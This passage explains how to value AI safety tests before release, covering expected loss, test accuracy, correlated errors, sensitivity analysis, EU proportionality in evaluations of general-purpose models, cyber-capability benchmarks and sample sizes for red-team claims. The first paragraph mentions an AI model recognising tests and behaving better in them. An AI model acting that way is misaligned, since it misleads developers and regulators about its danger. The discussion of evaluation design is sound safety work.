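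The developer also needs to know how good the test is. If it believes the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous AI models but the true figure is 50, it will release after a clean result when it should not. Its expected loss is then 5.7, compared with 5 without the test. Data can therefore do harm when the analyst misjudges their quality, for example because an AI model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

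Shared errors also reduce the value of a second test. A second test of the same quality raises the total value from 2.15 to 3.27 if its errors are independent of the first test's, but it adds nothing if both tests always make the same mistakes.

No formula can value evidence about a danger that the analyst has not thought of. If the risk model includes only two ways that an AI model can be dangerous, the calculation gives no value to an open-ended search for a third. Organisations that rely completely on the calculation would probably do too little exploratory research. The calculation may also leave out research that other people pay for, and Veneziano's result shows that such research can matter to a decision.

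When the full calculation is too difficult, engineers can use sensitivity analysis as a rougher guide. Li and colleagues recommend this method, which shows which inputs most affect a structure's estimated failure probability, so that engineers can collect data on those first. It doesn't require agreement about losses, but it can misdirect spending, because an input with a large effect may be too expensive to measure or may never change the decision.

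### Weighing AI evaluations under EU law

European regulators face a version of this problem when they require companies to test AI models. Under EU law, a measure must be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to evaluations of general-purpose AI models, drawing on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office convened.

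In their account, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary if every less burdensome evaluation would be less informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as interference with the company's business.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap evaluations and moving to more demanding ones if results are unclear or worrying. They compare three evaluations of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the code that contains the flaw. If the model still fails, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most.

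The release example shows why this order can make sense. Suppose a cheap screening test flags every dangerous AI model and 40 per cent of safe ones. An AI model that isn't flagged can be released without any expected loss. The developer withholds a flagged model, and the chance of a flag is 46 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.46 × 5, or 2.3. The screening test is therefore worth 2.7, more than the 80 per cent test.

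If the AI model passes the screening test, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 22 per cent. The 80 per cent test would then be worth nothing. A test that caught 95 per cent of dangerous AI models, with the same rate of false alarms, would be worth about 2.5 if its errors were unrelated to the screening result. The developer would have to pay for it less than half the time.

Developers can do some of this planning before they collect any results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for whether a test of a given size could support a safety claim, given the rate of harm and the required standard of evidence. By the rule of three, for example, a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the regulator requires that evidence for a release, fewer tests cannot lead to approval, although they might still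 reveal a problem worth fixing.

Mougan and colleagues, who do not assign a value to information, call weighing it against the burden an open challenge. This is partly because one evaluation may be more realistic and another more precise, and there is no agreed way to combine realism and precision. They think the final choice needs a value judgement as well as science.

They would also judge the burden relative to the company's size and capacity, so a small company might not have to run an evaluation that a large one would. The budget would then affect the decision about which data to collect, as it should, without changing what anyone says about the risk. They add that regulators should consider how far a company's constraints are self-inflicted. A developer that left itself only three days for testing could then not cite its own deadline as evidence that a longer evaluation was too burdensome.
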